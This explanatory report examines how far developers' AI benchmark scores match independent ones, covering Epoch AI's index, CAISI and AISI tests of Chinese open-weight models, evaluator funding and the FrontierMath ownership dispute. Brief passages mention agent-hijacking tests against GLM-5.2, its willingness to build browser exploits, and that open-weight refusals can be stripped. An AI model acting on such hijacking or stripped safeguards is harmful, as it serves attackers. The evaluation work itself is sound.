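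The same correction changes how older results should be read. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old Tiers 1–3, where 43% of the problems had errors, so it had probably solved almost 90% of the problems that could be solved. The old version was still useful for ranking models because the errors affected them all, but it understated how much mathematics they could do.

### Epoch AI's hub and Capabilities Index

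Epoch AI can't run every benchmark, so its hub also includes other people's scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 itself, counting the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately. Scores for another 32 come from outside leaderboards, including those of ARC Prize and METR. For the other 14, Epoch AI relies on developers' reports.

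Developers may report only their better results. Epoch AI expects its own runs and the outside leaderboards to dilute this bias, because they publish low scores as well as high ones. Most of the 14 developer-reported benchmarks are old tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, which are too easy to measure current models well. The bias is therefore probably a bigger problem for the index's older scores.

Different models have taken different tests, so a plain average would reward a model for taking easy ones. The index instead borrows a method from educational testing, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapted for AI. It assumes that

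expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model with an index of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, where α is 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21.

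Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores 0. For example, a score of 85% on a test with four options per question becomes 80%. It also adjusts for known errors, such as those in the old FrontierMath. It then estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

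If a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different reasoning settings or hosts, Epoch AI uses the highest. This makes sense for measuring the best a model can do, but the highest of several scores is often partly due to luck. A model that testers have run in many ways has more chances at a lucky score than one they have run once.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had an index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. By the formula, a two-point lead is worth at most about 10 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 4 on one like WeirdML. Astra had a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it had 164 and Fable 5.1 had 167, so the overall index would have misled a company choosing a model to write code.

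Artificial Analysis uses a simpler index, a weighted average of nine evaluations that it runs itself, but the set of tests keeps changing. It dropped GPQA Diamond in September 2026 and Humanity's Last Exam in October, so a rise or fall between versions of the index may come from the change in tests. Epoch AI's method handles such changes better because it links old and new tests through models that were evaluated on both. However, a model's score on Epoch AI's index can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other models.

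### Money, delay and rate limits

Long agent tasks have made independent scores expensive. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings in each of its two harnesses. At list prices, the 12 runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each and almost $360,000 in total. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, so it must have made an exception. Doing even the cheapest run 16 times, as Epoch AI does with GPQA Diamond, would cost about $277,000. Epoch AI leaves some benchmarks to outside leaderboards because it can't afford to run them.

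Developers can publish scores on launch day, but outsiders usually need longer. ARC Prize promises to publish within 30 days of a model's release or of finishing its tests, but it doesn't promise to test every model. Claude Fable 5 was available by mid-June 2026, but when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published ARC-AGI-3 result. Early access, which Epoch AI had for GPT-5.4, shortens the wait but makes the timing depend on the developer.

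Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send, also slow the work and can distort a score. In its comparison of hosts, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted the question as wrong, which substantially lowered some hosts' scores for GLM-4.6. It did this to see how much the choice of host affects scores. For its normal results, it almost always resolves the errors first. Artificial Analysis tries up to 30 times, has a person review whatever still fails, and withholds the result if the failures have affected it. ARC Prize leaves out any reasoning setting that it can't complete reliably and explains why. Such failures are more common at the higher settings, so the missing result may be the model's best.

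## How developers' scores compare with independent ones

When outsiders rerun a simple public benchmark, they usually get a score close to the developer's. Gaps tend to be larger on tests where a model works as an agent, and those tests are also more likely to have only the developer's score. The evidence for both statements is limited because few models have comparable developer and independent scores on the same benchmark.

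### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

In the cleanest comparison, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's score on GPQA Diamond with the score Epoch AI measured itself. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Mistral had published no score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from another outside tester, which Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | z | p |
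|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

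For each model, Epoch AI calculated

z = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) / Epoch AI's standard error

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two scores differed only by chance. A value below 0.05 would have counted as significant, and none came close. Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. It also found no sign of majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer.

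But the test can only detect large gaps. To be significant, a gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Opus 4.1. A developer could add three points to every score and still pass. The test would have detected the 10-point gap for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not among the eight. With a standard error of 3 points, that gap has a z of 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.001.

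With the developers' answers to each question, Epoch AI could have detected smaller gaps between its scores and theirs, because the choice of questions in the benchmark affects both scores alike. The 2.8-point gap for Llama 4 Maverick could be due to chance if Meta ran the benchmark only once, but it would need another explanation if Meta averaged 16 runs, as Epoch AI did.

Developers' scores probably run slightly higher than Epoch AI's, which is easier to see by looking at the models together than by testing them one at a time. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, there would be about a 6% chance of six or more being higher. A t-test, which also accounts for the size of the gaps, gives a p-value of about 0.02 and a 95% interval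 of 0.2 to 2.1 points for the average gap.

A difference this small has several innocent explanations. Epoch AI's set-up may lower every model's score slightly, for example through its strict rule on answer format. Publishing the better of two runs would also be enough to produce the difference, since in Miller's example it adds about 1.6 points on average.

Figures from CAISI fit the first explanation better. In a late 2025 evaluation, CAISI measured 86.9% for GPT-5 and 72.6% for DeepSeek R1, both slightly above the developers' scores. The two outside testers' scores for GPT-5 differed by 2.4 points, twice as much as either differed from OpenAI's.

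### Half of the scores that anyone could compare diverged

A much larger study seems to contradict Epoch AI's result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, as of June 2026. Only one organisation had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported a score for the same model, benchmark and metric, and the scores diverged in 94 of them (51.9%).

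Reuel and colleagues count scores as diverging if

(highest score − lowest score) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale) > 0.05

On a scale from 0 to 100, that means a difference of more than five points. None of Epoch AI's eight gaps would count.

The groups also include differences that are not between a developer and an outsider. In one published example, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, according to Hugging Face, and 61.8% according to the non-profit Arcadia Impact. Neither organisation built the model. The largest Llama 3.2 model has about 90 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the two scores probably belong to different models. In another example, GPT-5's scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. LLM Stats collects developers' own figures, so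 the independent score may well have been higher.

Mistakes in matching names would also produce false divergences. The study used software to match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and for the same benchmark or metric. When the researchers checked samples of 200 by hand, the software had correctly matched 98.3% of the models, 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. If the errors are independent, it identifies all three correctly only about 66% of the time. A wrong match can put two different tests in one group. It can also split one test into two, which hides an independent check and makes the 98.2% figure too high. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

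The five-point rule also does not account for chance. With the amount of randomness in Miller's example, two testers who each ran GPQA Diamond once with identical settings would get scores more than five points apart about a fifth of the time.

The study also reports a much lower figure for divergence. Of the roughly 900 combinations with several reporters, 7.2% (about 65) had a divergent score. This figure apparently includes many combinations whose scores the software could not compare, while the 51.9% covers only the groups that it could.

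Epoch AI's finding and the audit's are therefore compatible. Epoch AI picked one simple test and made sure it was comparing the same model, while the audit used whatever was in its database. The audit's result is a good reason to check where two published scores came from before comparing them, but it is poor evidence that developers exaggerate.

The only reporter of a score in the 98.2% is often a third party rather than the developer. For GPT-5, for example, 186 of the 213 results came from third parties. Few models have both a developer's score and an outside score on the same benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, 12 of 401 models had both. The database misses some independent scores. For example, it lists FrontierMath among the benchmarks that only OpenAI had reported for GPT-5, although Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself.

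The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The higher share on agentic benchmarks is unfortunate because those scores depend heavily on the harness, which makes a second measurement more important.

When two scores differ, readers usually can't find out why. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the token limit, was missing from 96.5% of the results. In 180 combinations that had entries from both a developer and an outsider, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' gave 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have disclosed their settings in documents that the database doesn't include.

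The charts in a developer's report can also combine scores from different testers. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that 22 took at least some of the competing models' scores from other reports. Developers reran the competing models in a common set-up for only eight of the reports, and eight included any third-party evaluation. In most of these reports, a new model's lead over its rivals may therefore come partly from differences between testers.

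### An average gap of five points

*Close, But How Close?* (2026) directly compares developers' scores with independent ones, on more benchmarks than Epoch AI did. Sam Donahue wrote it as a fellow of SPAR, an AI safety research programme. Across 194 pairs of scores for the same model and benchmark, the developer's score was on average 5.0 points higher than the independent one, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6.

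The average is a poor guide to any particular score. An interval that wide from 194 pairs implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The gaps are skewed, so a few very large ones pull the average up. In the project's worked example, the developer of a model called MiMo-V2-Flash reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond, while Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%.

It is also unclear how much of the five points is exaggeration. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project used a language model to match the names of models and benchmarks, and to judge whether the two testers had used similar methods when the documentation didn't settle the question. Developers' settings are often missing, so many of those judgments must have been guesses. Donahue's own audit of the project lists 27 problems, including a bias in the selection of model versions for the comparison.

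The study found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. Its front page gives a p-value of 0.29, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. The project doesn't explain the discrepancy, but neither value is evidence that Chinese developers inflate their scores more.

SPAR's average gap is more than four times the gap in Epoch AI's table. Part of the difference probably comes from the benchmarks, because each GPQA Diamond answer is a single letter, which leaves a tester few decisions to make. Mismatched versions and settings may account for much of the rest. Without other information, a reader could reasonably expect an independent score to be a little lower than the developer's, by about a point on a multiple-choice test and perhaps by several points on a more complicated one.

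### Where the large gaps come from

Large gaps between a developer's score and an independent one generally arise because the two tests used different models, settings or questions, because the developer published only its better results, or both.

The best-known case, from 2025, may have involved three of these at once. When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, it reported scoring more than 25% on FrontierMath. When the model went on sale the following April, Epoch AI measured about 10%, TechCrunch reported. A 15-point gap on a test with hundreds of problems is far too large to be due to chance.

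Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power. OpenAI had also used a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI's had 290. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, added that the model on sale was a different one, tuned for use in products. OpenAI had not invented its score, and its December results had included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's. The better-known, higher score came from a system that customers couldn't buy.

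**Different models.** In the same month, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The version that ranked second was an experimental one, tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Yet Meta's score for Maverick on GPQA Diamond was within three points of Epoch AI's, so an accurate score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee that a developer's other scores are accurate.

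A developer can also compare its model with an outdated version of a competitor's. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan describes how Anthropic in 2024 compared Claude 3 Opus's scores with GPT-4's from March 2023. By then OpenAI was selling GPT-4 Turbo, which scored higher than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan didn't think the choice unreasonable, since those were the scores OpenAI had published, and still judged Claude 3 slightly better in use.

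**Different settings.** Different settings probably explain the Claude 3.5 Sonnet gap. In another case from 2024, it is clear which setting mattered. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, after letting the model reason step by step. Its chart compared this score with those of models that had not reasoned this way. Without the reasoning, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, and its lead over Claude 3 Opus shrank from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI mentioned the reasoning in the caption, but not that the other models had gone without it.

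Settings matter more on coding tests. OpenAI announced a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI measured 63.0%. Their scores on GPQA Diamond differed by 1.2 points. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token budget. In this case, CAISI's score is likely to be a worse guide than OpenAI's to what GPT-5 can do.

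A tester who does not find the developer's prompt might wrongly conclude that the developer exaggerated its scores. In 2026, when CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used Z.ai's own prompt for mathematics. Without that prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

**Selective reporting.** A developer can leave out whole benchmarks or individual runs. Chan noticed that the announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic used for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four. Dropped runs are harder to detect. If a developer ran GPQA Diamond five times and published the best result, the score would be about 3.4 points too high on average, given the randomness in Miller's example, and Epoch AI's test would not detect this.

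In a risk test, the choice of statistics can make a result look more reassuring. OpenAI studied whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. Experts with access to the model did better at every stage, and students did better at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests, so it made its threshold for statistical significance five times stricter, and the improvement was no longer significant. Chan argues that the stages are parts of one task and that their combined effect was significant. OpenAI's correction is standard practice when tests are separate, so the disagreement is about method. Outsiders could question the method only because OpenAI had published the results for each stage.

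### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A developer's scores can differ from independent ones because the two sets of tests use different questions. This happened in 2026 with DeepSeek's open-weight model V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then around two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

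CAISI ran the model on servers it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty installation. It had also chosen the nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
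| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |

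V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but is well behind on the last three tests. DeepSeek had not reported results for those three. DeepSeek's published scores can therefore be accurate and still make the model look better than it is.

CAISI combined the results with a formula much like the one behind Epoch AI's index, except that every task has the same slope. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

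The eight-month lag depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It weighted five domains equally, so the single hacking test and the single abstract reasoning test each counted as much as all the mathematics tests together. V4 Pro was weak on those two tests. A user who mainly wanted help with mathematics would see hardly any lag. The hacking score is also an estimate, because CAISI ran only a sample of the tasks and inferred the rest.

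It isn't clear why V4 Pro did worse on these tests. Developers can tune a model to well-known public benchmarks, which could explain why the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 was 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points on CAISI's private PortBench. But PortBench also tests a different skill, translating whole programs into another programming language, and V4 Pro may simply be worse at that. Outsiders couldn't investigate because CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench.

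CAISI also belongs to a government that regards China as a rival in AI, which is a reason to want its results confirmed. Epoch AI's own index provides some confirmation, showing that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI has also published findings favourable to Chinese models. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, found that they lagged behind American models on cost, performance and security, but in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

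### GLM-5.2 and the Kimi models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the developer's claims with CAISI's own results. Z.ai had written that on standard coding benchmarks the model was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out in June. But on PortBench it scored 41.7% (standard error 4.5 points), compared with 60.7% (standard error 4.0 points) for Opus 4.8. The 19-point gap is about three times its standard error of 6 points. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

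As with DeepSeek, CAISI reproduced the two Z.ai scores it checked, on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. The disagreement was about how far the scores generalise.

Z.ai had published nothing on hacking, on safeguards or on whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, so CAISI's report has only its own results on these subjects. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the model. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser engine. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models. These refusal rates are a best case, because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

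CAISI has also tested two of Moonshot AI's Kimi models. In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The evaluation also measured political censorship. In Chinese, K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had since stopped publishing such results. An official evaluator can report selectively too, and readers will notice a missing result only if they know it used to be published.

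The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI / CAISI say they could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the best American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome.

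The assessment has weaknesses that critics often find in developers' reports. It gives results for the best American models without naming them, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. Its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone, although it notes this and gives K3 a wider interval. It puts GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI had published 21.4% two weeks earlier. This difference hardly matters next to the lead of the American models, but it shows that even the same evaluator's score for the same model can move by a few points within a month.

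### A lag of four to seven months in hacking

In July 2026, Britain's AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on cyber tasks. For each open model, it looked for closed models with about the same results and counted the months between the release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

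CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's. The two institutes used different tasks, so their agreement makes the four-month figure more believable. The seven-month figure is less certain, as AISI acknowledges, because AISI has only a few simulated networks.

The range of four to seven months understates how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags. The model was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on long attacks must therefore be more than seven months.

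AISI's testing may slightly underestimate the open models, since AISI made no special effort to get their best performance. The open models were also much cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, though extra attempts don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

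A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far behind a model is in ability. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI says made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. AISI warns that the lag of four to seven months doesn't predict when open models will make the same jump. Kimi K3 had not made it by July, but Mythos Preview was then only three months old, so a lag of four to seven months would put the jump after July.

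## Who pays, who owns the test and what gets published

CAISI has no commercial reason to want a low score for DeepSeek, but it is part of the US government, which competes with China. An evaluator can be independent of the developer and still depend on someone else, so it helps to ask separately who pays the evaluator, whether it needs access to the next model, who owns the test, who chose what to test, and who can block publication of the results.

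### Six evaluators compared

| Evaluator | Main income | Access to new models | Tests | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British government | By developers' invitation | Mostly its own, kept private | Public summaries, without high-risk details |
| CAISI | US government | Voluntary agreements | Public and private benchmarks | Officials told it to pause in June 2026 |
| METR | Donations | Private arrangements | Mostly its own | Its own reports |
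| Apollo Research | Philanthropic money at its founding | Private arrangements | Its own tests for scheming | Often in developers' system cards |
| Epoch AI | Donations, plus paid work for developers and others | Mostly after release | Public benchmarks, and FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned | Its own website |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and commissioned research | Mostly after release | Mostly public benchmarks | Its own website |

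Because the two institutes are publicly funded, they depend on politicians rather than on the companies. CAISI's responsibilities are not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so it might lack the authority to do its job even with a larger budget.

Epoch AI publishes more about its money than most. *Our funding* lists every donation it has received of $70,000 or more. Donations with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022, about 96% of it from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Epoch AI doesn't disclose what these clients paid, so outsiders can't work out how much of its income comes from the companies whose models it scores.

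Before it takes on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. It allows some work to go unpublished, such as advice to governments on sensitive subjects. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that they would rise when its work matters most. One benchmark score is unlikely to move those stocks much, but an organisation that measures AI progress would look more neutral if it didn't own them.

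The evaluators also have ties to one another that the table does not show. METR hired Epoch AI in 2025 to build a software engineering benchmark, and the British department that houses AISI has used Epoch AI as a consultant. One of Epoch AI's founders, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start Apollo. None of this is improper in such a small field, but when two evaluators agree, it is worth checking whether they worked on the same tests.

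Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis risk the least by angering a developer, because they can test most models as paying customers. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organization was considering pre-release work but worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. It has since accepted early access to at least one model, GPT-5.4.

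Whoever decides what an outside review covers can shape its findings without changing a score. For example, OpenAI asked the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack to cover only one week. Even if they were free to write what they thought about that week, they couldn't have reported on the week before it.

### FrontierMath and its owner

FrontierMath is an example of a test that a developer both pays for and owns. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems.

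Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owns the problems and can see the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50. Epoch AI can run any model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

Under the contract, Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but got it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model with a record score on FrontierMath. The updated paper thanked OpenAI for its support but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers. Epoch AI explained this in January 2025, after public criticism.

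Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. They had followed strict rules to keep their work secret, such as not discussing problems by email. Epoch AI's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch AI told only those who asked. Some might have declined to take part if they had known. Epoch AI has said it was a mistake not to tell them.

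The worry was that OpenAI would train its models on the problems. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that only a verbal agreement prevented this. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide development of o1 or o3.

Owning the test can also help a developer that never trains on the problems, because it can run the test privately as often as it likes. Suppose it tries 20 equally good training methods on 290 problems, and each method solves about a quarter of them. Luck alone could put the best of the 20 scores as much as 5 points above the true rate. If the developer then builds on the top-scoring method, it gradually fits its methods to those problems, which a competitor without access to them can't do.

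The held-back solutions were supposed to provide a check, but Epoch AI was still finishing that set in January 2025, a month after the o3 announcement. The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the set was inadequate anyway, because OpenAI would own and see the statements of these 50 problems too. He wrote that a proper test would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

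Romer's objection was reasonable, because a company that has the problem statements can pay mathematicians to solve them or learn which topics come up. Epoch AI later partly addressed it by withholding 20 Tier 4 problems, including their statements, from OpenAI.

In June 2025 Epoch AI conceded that OpenAI's sole access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results. Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, name their funders before release and offer AI companies equal access. It has partly followed through with a newer set of unsolved problems. On its *FrontierMath* page for that set, Epoch AI offers any company the programs that check proposed solutions, for a fee, and commits to giving nobody exclusive access. Since the problems are unsolved, there is no answer key to leak, although a company that buys a checking program can use it to score its own attempts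 in private. The ownership of the original FrontierMath has not changed, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still disclosed that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of it.

Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking and that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The first claim is fair, at least for OpenAI's own scores in the months when nobody could check them. The second goes too far, because OpenAI's money and ownership did not stop Epoch AI from publishing its own score for the released o3, which was far below the one OpenAI had advertised.

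### What developers let evaluators publish

Evaluators who test a model before release normally see confidential information, so the developer may want to review what they write. METR noted in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report for this reason, and added that the other reports on its website had not needed such approval. There is no sign that OpenAI changed the findings, but readers can consider the possibility only because METR disclosed the review.

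Many outside results reach the public as a few paragraphs in the developer's system card, where the developer decides how much space they get and what to leave out. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview described outside cyber tests without naming the tester. AISI's own report on the model gave the number of attempts and the token limit, which readers need to interpret the scores. Apollo also published its GPT-5 results separately, so readers can compare its account with OpenAI's.

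Some redactions are justified, since an attacker could learn from a report which request gets past a filter. Anthropic made a good arrangement for its 2025 sabotage risk report by giving METR both the redacted and the full version. An evaluator that sees both can tell readers whether the missing passages would change the conclusion, provided it is free to say that they would.

Classified tests are harder for outsiders to judge. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share an assessment with developers and researchers. The rules of the process are also secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the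 National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents.

### CAISI's halted reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

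The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern justifies withholding methods and perhaps some scores, but it hardly explains halting all public reports. Gizmodo also describes a fight inside the administration over who should review models, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

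The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

After the Journal's story, CAISI still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, its test of Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, and the published Kimi K3 results did not name the American models used for comparison. An instruction that covered only American models would explain this, but the administration has not published the instruction's terms.

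Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The reports had not resumed by November, when two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also lost two directors since April, one within days of being hired, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre still released a draft guide to methods that month, but no findings about a particular model.

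Critics told the AP they feared the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and perhaps money. Both could be right, but more money would do little for people outside government if the centre weren't free to publish, because they couldn't tell whether its silence about a model meant it had found no problems.

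### What a report has to contain

Publishing a report is only useful if it includes enough detail for others to judge the test. STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and others proposed in 2025, has 28 criteria, in six groups, for what reports on chemical and biological benchmarks should include.

| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The ability tested, which scores would rule a danger in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
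| Questions and grading | Their number and type, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, which safeguards were on, and the prompts, tools and other techniques |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Human scores and how the testers recruited and motivated people, or why there are none |
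| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, the time allowed before release and any disagreements |

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored each benchmark separately and counted a criterion as met if the report satisfied it at least partly. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one laboratory test and 8 of 22 on another. The Claude report's best result was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19.

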